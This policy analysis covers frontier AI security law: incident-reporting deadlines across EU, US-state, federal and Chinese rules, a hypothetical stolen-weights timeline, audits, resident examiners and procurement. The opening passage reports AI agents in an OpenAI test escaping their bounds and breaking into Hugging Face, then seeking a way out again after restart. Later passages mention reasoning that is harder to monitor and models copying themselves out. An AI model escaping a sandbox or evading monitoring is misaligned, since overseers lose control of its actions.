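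METR wants independent investigators to look for such causes after an incident. The investigators would need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Few conventional security firms are equipped to do this.

OpenAI has an interest in describing the incident as a new kind of problem, because this draws attention away from the alert of 27 June. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, a group that campaigns against monopolies, told Tom's Hardware that many safety concerns are sincere but that commercial considerations also play a large part, because cheaper open-weight models threaten the big American developers. Duties on inference providers would fall partly on companies that host those models. The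 duties may still be justified, but lawmakers should ask who would bear the cost.

EFF is right that ordinary practice could have prevented the break-in, because stopping the test on 27 June would probably have been enough. But OpenAI's response on 5 July was fairly ordinary too, and it did not keep the agents offline for long. The company shut down the affected service, removed its known weaknesses and rebuilt it, which might have kept out a human intruder for some time. The agents were back online within three days because OpenAI had restarted the same test with models that had already learned to look for a way out.

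The law can therefore impose an ordinary duty to keep agents within the bounds of the test, watch them, and stop the test when they leave those bounds. Deciding how to meet that duty takes knowledge of AI, and the right methods will change. Chain-of-thought monitoring would probably have helped in July, but Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI found the written reasoning of its next model, GPT-6 Astra, harder to monitor. A statute should therefore leave the choice of technique to guidance, which agencies can revise more easily.

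IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) reports that security practitioners still see open questions about which standards and controls the industry should adopt. Lawmakers could begin by requiring a named senior executive to approve any restart after an escape and to record why the agents could not escape again. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to examine the message board before it resumed testing on 7 July.

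## Reporting security incidents to authorities

A developer that discovers a break-in or a stolen model may have to report it to several authorities, each with its own form and deadline. Governments want these reports mainly so that they can protect people outside the company. Suppose three frontier laboratories use the same contractor, and one of its employees is stealing models. The first laboratory to notice can alert an authority, which may have to warn the other two in less than a fortnight to prevent further thefts.

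### The four parts of a reporting duty

A reporting rule must specify what counts as an incident, when the deadline starts, who receives the report and what it must contain. Two rules with the same 72-hour deadline can require reports on different days if their deadlines run from different events.

The reporting period for a single incident can start on different days under different rules. Suppose staff notice an odd transfer on Monday, confirm on Wednesday that it was a theft, and hear on Friday that the directors consider the loss important to investors. Under the EU's Code of Practice, the period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. A reasonably likely suspicion is enough to trigger the duty, so a cautious company would start counting on Monday. Under the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, the period starts when the company becomes aware of a breach, which European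 regulators take to mean reasonable certainty, so probably Wednesday. Under the rules of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, it starts when the company decides that the incident is material, which is Friday. The company may not delay that decision unreasonably.

Under New York's RAISE Act, the reporting period starts when a developer determines that an incident has occurred, or knows enough to reasonably believe that one has. A company therefore can't delay its report by refusing to reach a conclusion.

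| Rule and status in December 2026 | What counts | Deadline for the first report | Who receives it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, voluntary | Serious cybersecurity breach, including stolen weights | 5 days from awareness of the model's involvement | European AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Dates, harm, chain of events, model, evidence, response, advice to authorities |
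| California, SB 53, in force | Theft of, or tampering with, weights that causes death or injury; three other kinds of incident | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; in imminent danger, an appropriate authority such as the police | Date, why it qualifies, short description, whether internal use was involved |
| New York, RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Same as California | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Office in the Department of Financial Services; in imminent danger, an appropriate authority | Same as California |
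| FRONTIER Act, July text, not law | Any unauthorised access to weights, theft of them or tampering with them; three other kinds of incident | 72 hours, on one commentator's reading | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Officials could set the format |
| NIS2 Directive, applied through national laws | Incident that causes or could cause severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for a fuller notice | National cybersecurity response team or regulator | Suspected cause and cross-border effects, then severity and impact |
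| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting since 11 September 2026 | Exploited flaw or severe incident affecting a digital product's security | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for a fuller notice | National response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency | Product affected, nature of the problem, remedies |
| GDPR, in force | Personal data breach, unless a risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours from awareness | Data protection authority | Kind of breach, people affected, likely consequences, response |
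| CIRCIA, rule as proposed in 2024 | Substantial cyber incident at a critical infrastructure company | 72 hours from reasonable belief; 24 hours after paying a ransom | CISA | Systems affected, weaknesses exploited, methods, suspected attacker |
| SEC disclosure, in force for listed companies | Cyber incident material to investors | 4 business days after the company decides it is material | The public | Nature, scope, timing and impact |
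| China's incident reporting measures, in force since November 2025 | Incidents graded "relatively major" or worse | 1 hour for critical infrastructure operators, 4 hours for most other companies | Sector regulator and police, or provincial internet regulator | Systems affected, impact, steps taken, suspected cause |

The Code builds on Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act, which requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" but sets no number of days. The European Commission's text of the Code sets deadlines of two days for serious and irreversible disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm, such as damage to health or property.

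Illinois's SB 315 is similar to New York's law and takes effect on the same day. The U.S. House of Representatives referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on 23 July. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined AI package could be ready for a floor vote in December.

Congress left the details of the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) to the cybersecurity agency CISA, which proposed a rule in April 2024 and later postponed the final version to May 2026. Companies do not have to report incidents under the act until a final rule takes effect.

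### Theft without injury

According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their modification or exfiltration, counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it "results in death or bodily injury". Under that clause, the theft of a model is not reportable if it has not yet hurt anyone.

The law also covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has become real. Its $1 billion damage threshold includes the loss of intangible property, and a model's weights could conceivably be worth that much. However, a contractor copying the weights does not meet the test, because the loss must come from an incident in which the model itself does something dangerous, such as helping to make a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without human oversight or escaping its developer's control.

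If a model copied itself out of the company's systems, the company might have to report a loss above $1 billion even though nobody was hurt, because the model would have escaped control. Lawyers could dispute whether the company has "lost" a file that it still holds. Loss of equity value, such as a fall in the company's share price, does not count towards the $1 billion, as the California State Assembly's committee analysis notes.

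The 24-hour rule does not close the gap, because it covers only events that already count as "critical safety incidents" and pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. If a developer learned that a gang had stolen its model and planned to attack a hospital the next day, SB 53, read literally, would not require it to warn anyone until the attack succeeded. A court might read the clause more broadly, and any sensible company would call the police.

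The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same injury requirement. An earlier version did not limit reportable theft to cases involving injury. The National Law Review lists theft, unauthorised access, inadvertent release and "escape of model weights" among that version's reportable incidents. The final version, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, brought several definitions closer to California's, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), although it kept the shorter deadline. Harmonisation therefore reduced the information that developers must give New York about stolen models.

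Requiring reports only for incidents that cause injury keeps trivial reports away from the authorities. Without that limit, "unauthorised access" could include an employee briefly opening the wrong folder. The FRONTIER Act bill's definition, as summarised in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), includes unauthorised access to weights and loss of control, and does not mention injury. *Congress moves at tech pace* interprets this to mean that any model that breaks out of its testing sandbox would require a federal report within 72 hours. A laboratory that tests thousands of agents could therefore have to send many reports.

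A rival bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), takes a middle course. It covers unauthorised access to weights, their theft, and attempted theft that the developer reasonably judges had a credible prospect of success. PYMNTS reports that companies would have seven days from discovery to tell the Commerce Department, which would have 48 hours to inform Congress of the most serious threats. Reporting credible attempts is useful because attackers who fail at one developer may try another.

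The EU's Code explicitly lists the exfiltration of model weights as a serious cybersecurity breach. It defines exfiltration as access to the weights, or their transfer from secure storage, by the model itself or an unauthorised actor. A company that has signed the Code must therefore report a theft of model weights even if no one is hurt.

The AI Act is less clear on whether companies must report the theft of model weights. It defines a serious incident as an event in which an AI system leads to death, serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights duties, or serious harm to property or the environment. A theft that has hurt nobody meets this definition only if the loss counts as serious harm to property, and even then the AI system did not cause it. Under the Code's glossary, the Act's definitions prevail where the two conflict. A company that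 has not signed the Code could therefore argue that it has nothing to report. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions the Code leaves open. The Commission could settle the question of theft by stating that stealing a covered model's weights is always a serious incident.

### A stolen model, hour by hour

A hypothetical developer in California has $600 million in yearly revenue and no stock market listing. It sells access to its models in Europe through a German subsidiary and has signed the Code. Its next model has passed 10²⁶ operations, and it plans to release the model in both markets in the spring. At 09:00 on Monday 7 December 2026, an alert shows that a contractor's account copied the weights to an outside computer over the weekend.

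On Monday, the security team closes the account, preserves the logs and writes down who learned what and when, because the reporting deadlines depend on those times. By 15:00 it has confirmed that a complete copy of the file left the network. It doesn't yet know whether the contractor took the file or an outsider used the contractor's password, but the company would have to report under the Code in either case. The company's lawyers count every deadline from 09:00, when the alert first indicated that a theft was reasonably likely.

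The first possible deadline, 09:00 on Tuesday, comes from the NIS2 Directive, the EU's general cybersecurity law for important services. NIS2 does not list AI developers, but it covers cloud computing providers, and a company that sells the use of its models over the internet may count as one. Under the Commission's 2024 rules for cloud providers, an incident is significant if it could leak trade secrets, and unreleased weights are almost certainly trade secrets. If NIS2 applies, the company must send the German authorities an early warning stating whether it suspects a malicious act and whether the incident could affect other countries.

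The Cyber Resilience Act has the same 24-hour deadline, but it covers products such as phone apps and connected devices. Stealing an unreleased model does not by itself make a product on the market less secure. If someone could also have used the contractor's account to insert malicious code into the company's desktop app, the company may have to report the incident under this law too. Investigators therefore need to find out on the first day what else the account could access.

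By 09:00 on Thursday, 72 hours after the alert, the company must file the fuller NIS2 notice. It must also file a GDPR report by then if the theft exposed personal data, unless a risk to people is unlikely. The exposure is obvious if the account also gave access to customers' conversations, but it is harder to judge if only the weights were stolen, because models can memorise parts of their training data. In an opinion of December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, declined to treat every model trained on personal data as anonymous. The company therefore has to test whether someone could extract names or phone numbers from the stolen model, and three days is very little time for that.

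At this point, the developer does not have to report the theft to any American authority unless a final CIRCIA rule applies to it. Under the proposed rule, the duty to report would depend on whether the developer belonged to a covered sector, such as information technology, and whether the loss of confidentiality was "substantial". If Congress had passed the FRONTIER Act, the developer would have to report the theft by Thursday morning.

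The Code's five days end on Saturday 12 December. The initial report to the AI Office must include the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model involved, the available evidence, the company's response and any action it recommends to the authorities. The company states anything that is still unknown. The Commission has provided a template for these reports since 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025).

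The law firm act legal notes in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* that the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, but the firm is unsure whether this will hold in practice. The reporting template also lacks a field the firm would have expected, showing whether a report is initial, intermediate or final.

If a listed developer's directors concluded on Wednesday that the theft was material, the company would also have to publish a notice by Tuesday 15 December, and the thief could read it. The SEC lets companies leave out technical details that would hamper their response, but they can delay the notice only if the US Attorney General finds that publishing it would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety.

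California's 15-day reporting period ends on Tuesday 22 December, but the company does not have to report because nobody has been hurt. The state might still have a claim if the company's published framework promised to notify the authorities of any theft. China's rules do not apply because the company neither runs networks nor provides online services there.

By Christmas, the company has reported the theft of an American model to the EU's AI Office and possibly to Germany's cybersecurity agency, but it may not have told any California or US federal authority. It could report the theft to the FBI voluntarily, and probably should, because the FBI, unlike the AI Office, can investigate the contractor.

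In Europe, the final NIS2 report is due a month after Thursday's notice. The Code requires an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, so the next is due by 9 January, and a final report within 60 days of resolution. The company can't get the stolen file back, but under the Code's glossary the incident counts as resolved once the company has taken corrective measures to repair the harm where possible and has dealt with the resulting risks.

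The final report must also analyse the root cause, including any failure of the company's safeguards. The AI Office can compare this analysis with the developer's security goal. If the thief was an outsider not working for a state, the benchmark is the glossary's entry for "non-state external threats", which is narrower than the phrase suggests. The glossary describes about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. A theft by a lone amateur would therefore raise serious doubts about whether the company had met its goal.

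Suppose that in March a criminal uses the stolen model in an attack that kills a hospital patient. The theft has now resulted in death, so the developer must tell California within 15 days of discovering the connection. New York's 72-hour deadline would also apply if the developer had built or run the model partly in that state. Under the Code, the developer would have ten days to report its model's part in the death. The two American offices would first be officially told of the theft about three months after it happened, when a warning to other laboratories would be of little use.

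### A single European entry point

In November 2025 the Commission proposed a Digital Omnibus on data and cybersecurity, separate from the AI omnibus that took effect in July 2026. Companies would file incident reports through one portal run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, instead of reporting to each authority separately. The portal would build on the one ENISA runs for the Cyber Resilience Act and cover NIS2, the GDPR and several other laws, including the rules for banks. The proposal would also extend the GDPR's reporting deadline to 96 hours and require companies to notify regulators only of breaches that pose a high risk to people.

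In the example, the developer could submit its NIS2 and GDPR reports together through the proposed portal. It would still have to answer two sets of questions, because each law keeps its own definition of an incident. It would also have to report separately to the AI Office, because the portal would not cover the AI Act. This is a large omission for a frontier developer, since the report to the AI Office is the only one it can be sure it must file.

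Another European simplification also leaves out frontier models. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* explains that operators of high-risk AI systems in sectors with equivalent rules, such as NIS2, would report only fundamental rights violations under the AI Act and everything else under the sector's rules. The draft itself, the European Commission's *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), states that it does not cover the separate duty on general-purpose models under Article 55. The Commission could extend the same approach to that duty by accepting a NIS2 notice as the Code's initial report, if national authorities forwarded it to the AI Office.

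### Aligning reports in the United States

CIRCIA set up a council of federal agencies to align their reporting rules. In 2023 the Department of Homeland Security, which leads the council, counted 52 federal reporting requirements in force or proposed. It recommended a model definition of a reportable incident, a 72-hour deadline for most reports and a common form. CIRCIA also lets a company skip its report to CISA if it has already given another federal agency substantially similar information within a similar timeframe and the two agencies have agreed to share reports.

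This would spare companies some duplicate paperwork, but only for reports to federal agencies. It would not replace the public notice that the SEC requires for investors, or give California and New York reports of incidents that their own definitions exclude.

California and New York can accept a federal reporting rule in place of their own if the federal rule is at least as strict and is intended to address catastrophic risk. CIRCIA would probably fail the second condition, since Congress wrote it for cyber incidents in general. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, seems more likely to meet it. New York would also require a copy of each report when it is sent to the federal government, while California would not. The FRONTIER Act would let state attorneys general opt in to receive reports.

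The bill's main benefit for stolen weights would be to require a report, which none of the state rules clearly does. Uniformity would be a smaller benefit because the state rules are already similar.

### Common report formats

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, has proposed a shared list of questions in *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents*. The expert group's co-chairs included officials from the European Commission and two American bodies, NIST and the US AI Safety Institute, so the framework has a fair chance of influencing both the EU and the US. The Commission's draft guidance for high-risk systems already aims to align with the framework wherever possible.

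The OECD defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm. A quiet theft would at most be a "hazard", the OECD's term for an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. Research on AI incident reporting often leaves out such events too. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws lessons from nine safety-critical industries but excludes security incidents in which outsiders compromise the AI system. CSET also drew on practice in cybersecurity, transport and health care when it proposed a standard set of components for AI incident reports.

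The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, has a more suitable format for reporting a theft. In April 2025 it published the Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE), which covers cyberattacks and other operational failures at banks. FIRE gives each piece of information a standard definition and a machine-readable form. For example, a bank can enter the time of discovery once, use that entry in reports to several regulators, and update it later. FIRE does not set a common deadline or specify which incidents a bank must report.

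A shared incident report form for frontier AI could start with the facts that most of these reporting regimes request, such as the dates, what happened, the harm and the company's response. It would also need fields for the model involved, whether the thief took all the weights, and whether the stolen copy refuses dangerous requests. The AI Office and American agencies could adopt the form without changing any statute, so it is the quickest fix available.

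Developers may also write their own disclosure standards. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard* reported in September 2026 that OpenAI wanted one for disclosing alignment failures. The article also relays a Reuters claim that OpenAI had known about an incident but kept quiet until Reuters published its report. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation. A company standard could describe technical failures better than a general form, but a company that can choose when to use it may not disclose the most embarrassing cases.

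### The danger of pooling reports

An attacker who broke into a portal that collects reports from every frontier developer would learn which laboratories had been breached, how the intruders got in and which weaknesses remained open. In January 2024, intruders broke into a US government system, run by CISA, that held chemical plants' security plans. CISA found no evidence of data theft but warned the plants that it was possible.

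The existing laws mainly protect incident reports from publication. California and New York exempt the reports from their public records laws and publish only anonymous summaries, California from January 2027 and New York a year later. Because there are so few frontier developers, even an anonymous summary may be easy to trace to one of them. California's Attorney General and emergency office may also pass reports to the legislature, the governor and federal agencies, but must first strongly consider the risks to the developer's cybersecurity. New York's office may consider those risks before sharing reports but is not required to.

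Authorities can reduce the danger by collecting less information. To warn other laboratories on the first day, an authority needs to know that a theft took place, roughly how the thief got in and whom to call, but it doesn't need network diagrams or a list of unrepaired flaws. A shared portal could pass this short first report to each authority. The full technical analysis could go only to investigators with a reason to read it, who would do so on the developer's premises if necessary.

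Shorter reports would also make it easier to agree on a common deadline. A company can send a few lines within 72 hours without taking engineers away from responding to the break-in, and explain the root cause weeks later, as the Code already allows. But a common deadline would do little to get model theft reported while California and New York require a report only if the theft causes death or injury. Removing that condition for exfiltration would solve the problem. The states could keep it for unauthorised access alone, so that a company would not have to report an employee who opened the wrong folder.

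## How compliance is checked and enforced

An incident report reaches an authority only after something has gone wrong and the developer has noticed. To find weaknesses earlier, someone has to compare the security a developer promises with what its staff do.

Suppose a developer's framework promises that two people will approve every copy of its model weights, but night-shift engineers made 40 of last year's 2,000 copies alone, using an emergency administrator account because nobody was awake to approve them. Whether an outsider discovers this depends on what they are allowed to see.

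### Published frameworks and confidential reports

Anyone can read a company's published framework and compare it with others, but it shows only what the company has promised to do. Readers can't inspect the log of what was copied, so they can't tell whether staff on a night shift took a shortcut. In its November account of its safeguards, OpenAI lists several layers of isolation and reports that teams of its strongest models continuously try to break out of them. An internal advisory group may review the company's decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. These reviewers all belong to OpenAI or the foundation that controls it, so outsiders have to take the account largely on trust.

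California's SB 53 forbids large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their frameworks, unless they made the statements in good faith and on reasonable grounds. Managers who know about the emergency account can't lawfully claim that two people approve every copy. If nobody has told them, the exception may protect them, and the state may learn of the account only from a whistleblower. An expert panel convened by Governor Gavin Newsom recommended extending California's protections for AI whistleblowers to contractors and former employees, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026).

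A confidential report can contain more detail than a public one because the company need not worry about attackers reading it. The Model Report that developers send to the European AI Office could describe how a developer's approval system works and which accounts can bypass it. But the developer writes the report and selects the evidence, so the regulator will not learn from it about an emergency account that the developer's security team has never examined.

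### What to publish and what to withhold

Publishing security practices can help the thieves they are meant to stop. If a developer's framework included the software version of the server used to approve copies of the model weights, or disclosed that few staff work at night, an attacker could use those details to decide where and when to strike. If it included only "we restrict access to model weights", the public would have nothing to check. A sentence such as "two people approve every copy, each using a physical key" is specific enough to test and of little use to a thief, who would still need both keys.

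In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should remain safe even if the enemy knows how it works, as long as the key is secret. Cryptographers have followed this principle since. By the same reasoning, a developer can usually publish the design of its defences while withholding passwords, staff names and weaknesses it has not yet fixed.

SB 53 lets developers redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer decides what to cut, so it could hide an embarrassing gap by calling it a security detail. Because the developer must keep the full text, the Attorney General can compare the two versions in an investigation. Outside auditors with access to the full text, as in Illinois, could make that comparison every year.

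Under the EU's Code of Practice, officials see nearly everything, but the public may see very little because developers publish only a summary of their framework and Model Reports, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. Developers may remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. This approach is safer than California's if the AI Office reads the full reports carefully, but outsiders are less likely to notice what it misses.

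### Outside audits

An auditor can compare the promise with the records. An auditor who picked 100 of the 2,000 copies at random and asked who had approved each one would have about an 87 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 40 unapproved copies. The chance falls to zero if the emergency account leaves no entry in the log, so a careful auditor also checks the log against a record the engineers don't control, such as one of network traffic.

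Some auditors also judge whether the framework is good enough. They could object to a rule that allowed emergency copies without approval, even if staff had followed it.

Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028, as the lawyer Jonathan Tam notes in *United States*. These audits will check only compliance. Under the June draft that preceded the federal FRONTIER Act, large developers would have had to hire an "independent verification organization", an auditor licensed through a centre at NIST, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Twice a year, this auditor would have checked compliance and also assessed whether the developer's framework and risk monitoring were adequate.

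The bill introduced in July requires a yearly audit. One definition in its text, published by Representative Lori Trahan's office as *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), refers to a developer's framework, governance and risk monitoring "for achieving acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Auditors would need to agree on what is acceptable before they could apply such a test consistently.

California's SB 53 does not require audits, but the state has passed laws to create a registry of AI auditors and set standards for them, and Newsom has moved up the laws' start date. His panel wants the state to license auditors and to revoke the licences of those that lack independence or technical skill. It also suggests that officials, rather than AI companies, could assign auditors. A company that hires its own auditor can replace one who asks awkward questions. Rif Saurous of METR told a California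 Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories, Jefferson Public Radio reported.

The same concern applies to the White House Accord of September 2026. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) lists the signatories as President Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. Their voluntary pledges include having internal and external auditors assess safety.

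OpenAI has since signed agreements with four outside evaluators, partly to meet this commitment. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the evaluators may see unfinished models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs. Apollo Research will look for models that secretly work against their developers' intentions. METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will review the company's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training.

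This access is unusually deep and could reveal problems like those that led to the Hugging Face break-in. As described, none of the four projects examines whether a spy or an employee could copy the weights. OpenAI also chose the evaluators and decides what they may see.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other campaign groups argued in a September letter to the Senate that companies disclose only what they choose to when transparency is voluntary, and called for mandatory, independent audits. OpenAI told Newsom in October that it supported requiring annual independent audits, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Both sides accept audits in principle, so the harder questions are who chooses the auditor and whether the auditor may criticise the framework.

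### The European Commission's information requests

The European Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, it can require a provider to hand over documents and any other information needed to assess compliance, including information on security practices. The Commission must state the purpose of its request, specify the information it wants and set a deadline. In the example, it could ask for records of every use since January of any account that can copy the weights without approval.

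The regulator chooses the question here, and the company can't replace the regulator as it could an auditor. But the company still assembles the answer, so asking can't recover a missing log entry. To discourage evasion, the Act allows fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, even if the company's security is adequate.

If the answers are not enough, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. They can ask for access to the model through its programming interface, or for its source code. These two articles don't mention visits to data centres, so the Commission may find it easier to examine a model than the server room where its weights are stored. Under Article 93, it can ask a provider to fix a breach, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

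According to Commission guidelines, providers that have not signed the Code of Practice should expect more requests for information, because the AI Office knows less about how they comply. These requests may be the main way the Office checks security at a non-signatory such as Meta.

The UK government has no comparable power. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists gaps in British law, including the lack of statutory access to models and the need for independent verification of safety claims. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models, wrote in October that it was not seeking to mandate requirements for developers (*Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, 2026). Australia plans to go further. Its government announced in November that frontier companies would have to maintain security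 controls and allow independent evaluation of their models, and that a new regulator would enforce these duties (Piper Alderman, *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI*, 2026). It has not yet published a bill.

### Government testing

In the United States, Executive Order 14409 provides for voluntary government review of new models. Developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, and the order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

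The reviewers examine how well the model can hack, for example by finding and exploiting flaws in software. They do not audit the developer's security. In the example, engineers could go on copying the model's weights alone at night whatever score it received. The review can indicate how strong the developer's security should be, but not whether that security is in place.

Representative Josh Gottheimer's American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, would make a similar review compulsory. The NSA would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to examine a model's ability to help carry out cyberattacks or make biological, chemical or radiological weapons. Developers would generally have to follow its recommendations before release, unless the government missed its deadline. The review would still not cover developers' own defences against theft.

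The White House has kept its review framework secret. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, writes that the process developed informally during the summer, without published criteria or defined timelines. During that time, the government used an export control order to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days. De Mooy accepts that governments should review such models before release, but wants them to publish the thresholds that trigger a review and classify only the test methods, the approach US export controls have long taken to encryption.

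IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that the White House shared an outline of the framework with a handful of companies and that the non-profit Protect Democracy sued to obtain it. Dean Ball, who would regulate companies rather than models, warned in a comment reproduced in thezvi's newsletter *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* that classified testing could become compulsory licensing in practice. A company that doesn't know the criteria may find it safest to do whatever officials suggest.

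Government hackers could test security directly by attacking the company's systems with its permission. They might well find the emergency account, because intruders would look for an account that bypasses approval. None of the three state laws requires such a test.

### Examiners inside the company

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned policy paper from November, proposes placing federal examiners inside the companies that build the most advanced models. The examiners would have full access to facilities and models, and would check during development whether a model's safeguards matched its risks and protected it from theft and misuse. An examiner who spent a week with the night shift would probably see someone use the emergency account, whether or not the log recorded it.

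The idea has precedents. The Pentagon stations staff in weapons factories, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at least two resident inspectors at each operating nuclear plant. The commission also limits how long inspectors stay, so that they don't grow too close to the people they inspect. To address fears of political interference, the paper proposes confining the examiners to national security and keeping them out of content moderation and business decisions.

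Examiners also need a standard to apply. The paper proposes a common scale of AI hazards, modelled on the government's categories for nuclear facilities and biological laboratories, with required safeguards for each level. NIST, the national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would publish it within six months. Six months looks optimistic, since the SL5 Task Force took about a year to produce a first draft for one security level.

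Even constant access is not enough if nobody acts on what the examiners find. The Federal Reserve supervised Silicon Valley Bank before it collapsed in March 2023, and its own review concluded that supervisors had identified weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. An AI examiner would need the power to set a deadline for closing the emergency account and to penalise the company for missing it.

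### What RAND found in other industries

Mitch and colleagues looked for lessons in how American industries already enforce security rules. They compared regimes for chemical plants, the electricity grid, nuclear power, health records, payment cards and contractors that handle classified or sensitive defence information. They count seven regimes, although their overview also includes an eighth, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) for cloud services. In early 2025, they also interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity.

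Researchers identified four elements that a successful regime needs: a capable body in charge, clear security requirements, a way to verify compliance and a means of enforcement. Regimes that were weak in any of these tended to have more security gaps. The electricity industry's standards body, for example, ran a voluntary scheme, which some companies did not fully follow, until Congress gave it the power to penalise them in 2005. A review of the chemical plant rules found that the government had not updated its cybersecurity guidance in more than a decade.

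The Defense Department did not adequately verify that contractors followed its cybersecurity rules. It wrote the controls it wanted into contracts and could refuse future work to companies that ignored them, but it let contractors certify their own compliance. When auditors examined a sample in 2019, they found contractors that lacked multi-factor authentication, managed software weaknesses badly and protected sensitive information poorly. Many contractors must now pass an independent assessment to win a contract.

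California's frontier AI law resembles the earlier arrangement for defence contractors, because developers describe their own security and no outsider routinely checks it. The comparison isn't exact, because many defence suppliers are small firms without security teams, whereas large frontier developers have the staff to comply. But these developers can still make the contractors' mistake of assuming that a control works because it is written down.

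The study also recommends that requirements be proportionate to a company's risk and capacity, and that regulated companies be involved in writing the rules. It then sets out four models for AI.

| Model | How it would work | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | Congress creates a regulator that approves security plans, inspects sites, attacks companies' systems as a test and can suspend operations | High | High | High |
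| Authorisation for federal use | Developers pass an outside assessment before agencies may use their models | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | A consortium sets standards, reviews audits and lists certified companies publicly | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Companies choose their own practices while agencies share intelligence and expertise | Low | Low | Low |

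Government-enforced standards score highest on security because they would cover every high-risk developer and could require protection against foreign states. They would also cost the most and might slow research. An industry consortium understands the practical difficulties better, and companies may cooperate with it more willingly, but it has a reason to keep standards low enough for them to join. Mitch and colleagues would choose between these approaches mainly based on how dangerous frontier AI is.

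The researchers based the ratings on judgement, not measurement. They found too little public data on security performance to say which existing regime protects best, spoke to few current employees of AI laboratories and looked mainly at American examples. The high score for government enforcement also assumes a well-staffed regulator, an assumption that can easily fail. In their account of health care, the number of investigators enforcing the health privacy law fell by 30 per cent between 2010 and 2023, while complaints and incidents rose substantially.

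The White House Accord is closest to the self-regulation model. The audit duties in Illinois and the FRONTIER Act add outside verification, but neither would give a government inspector the role that RAND's strongest model requires.

### Procurement as a lever

A government can also set security requirements as a customer. Section 1513 of the US defence authorisation act for 2026 directs the Defense Department to write a security framework for the AI it buys and to apply it through its contracts. The framework must address insider threats, tampering, theft and supply-chain risks such as data poisoning. It covers model weights and training data as well as finished software, and the most capable systems should get the strongest protection.

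FedRAMP already works in a similar way for cloud services. A provider that wants to sell to federal agencies is assigned a low, moderate or high level according to the harm a breach could do. An outside assessor checks its controls, and the government can suspend the authorisation if the provider later falls short.

Such an authorisation covers a particular service, not the whole company. A developer could run the government's copy of a model in a well-guarded data centre and keep another copy on less secure servers, which a thief would target first. For frontier models, the contract would need to cover every copy of the weights, including those used for research.

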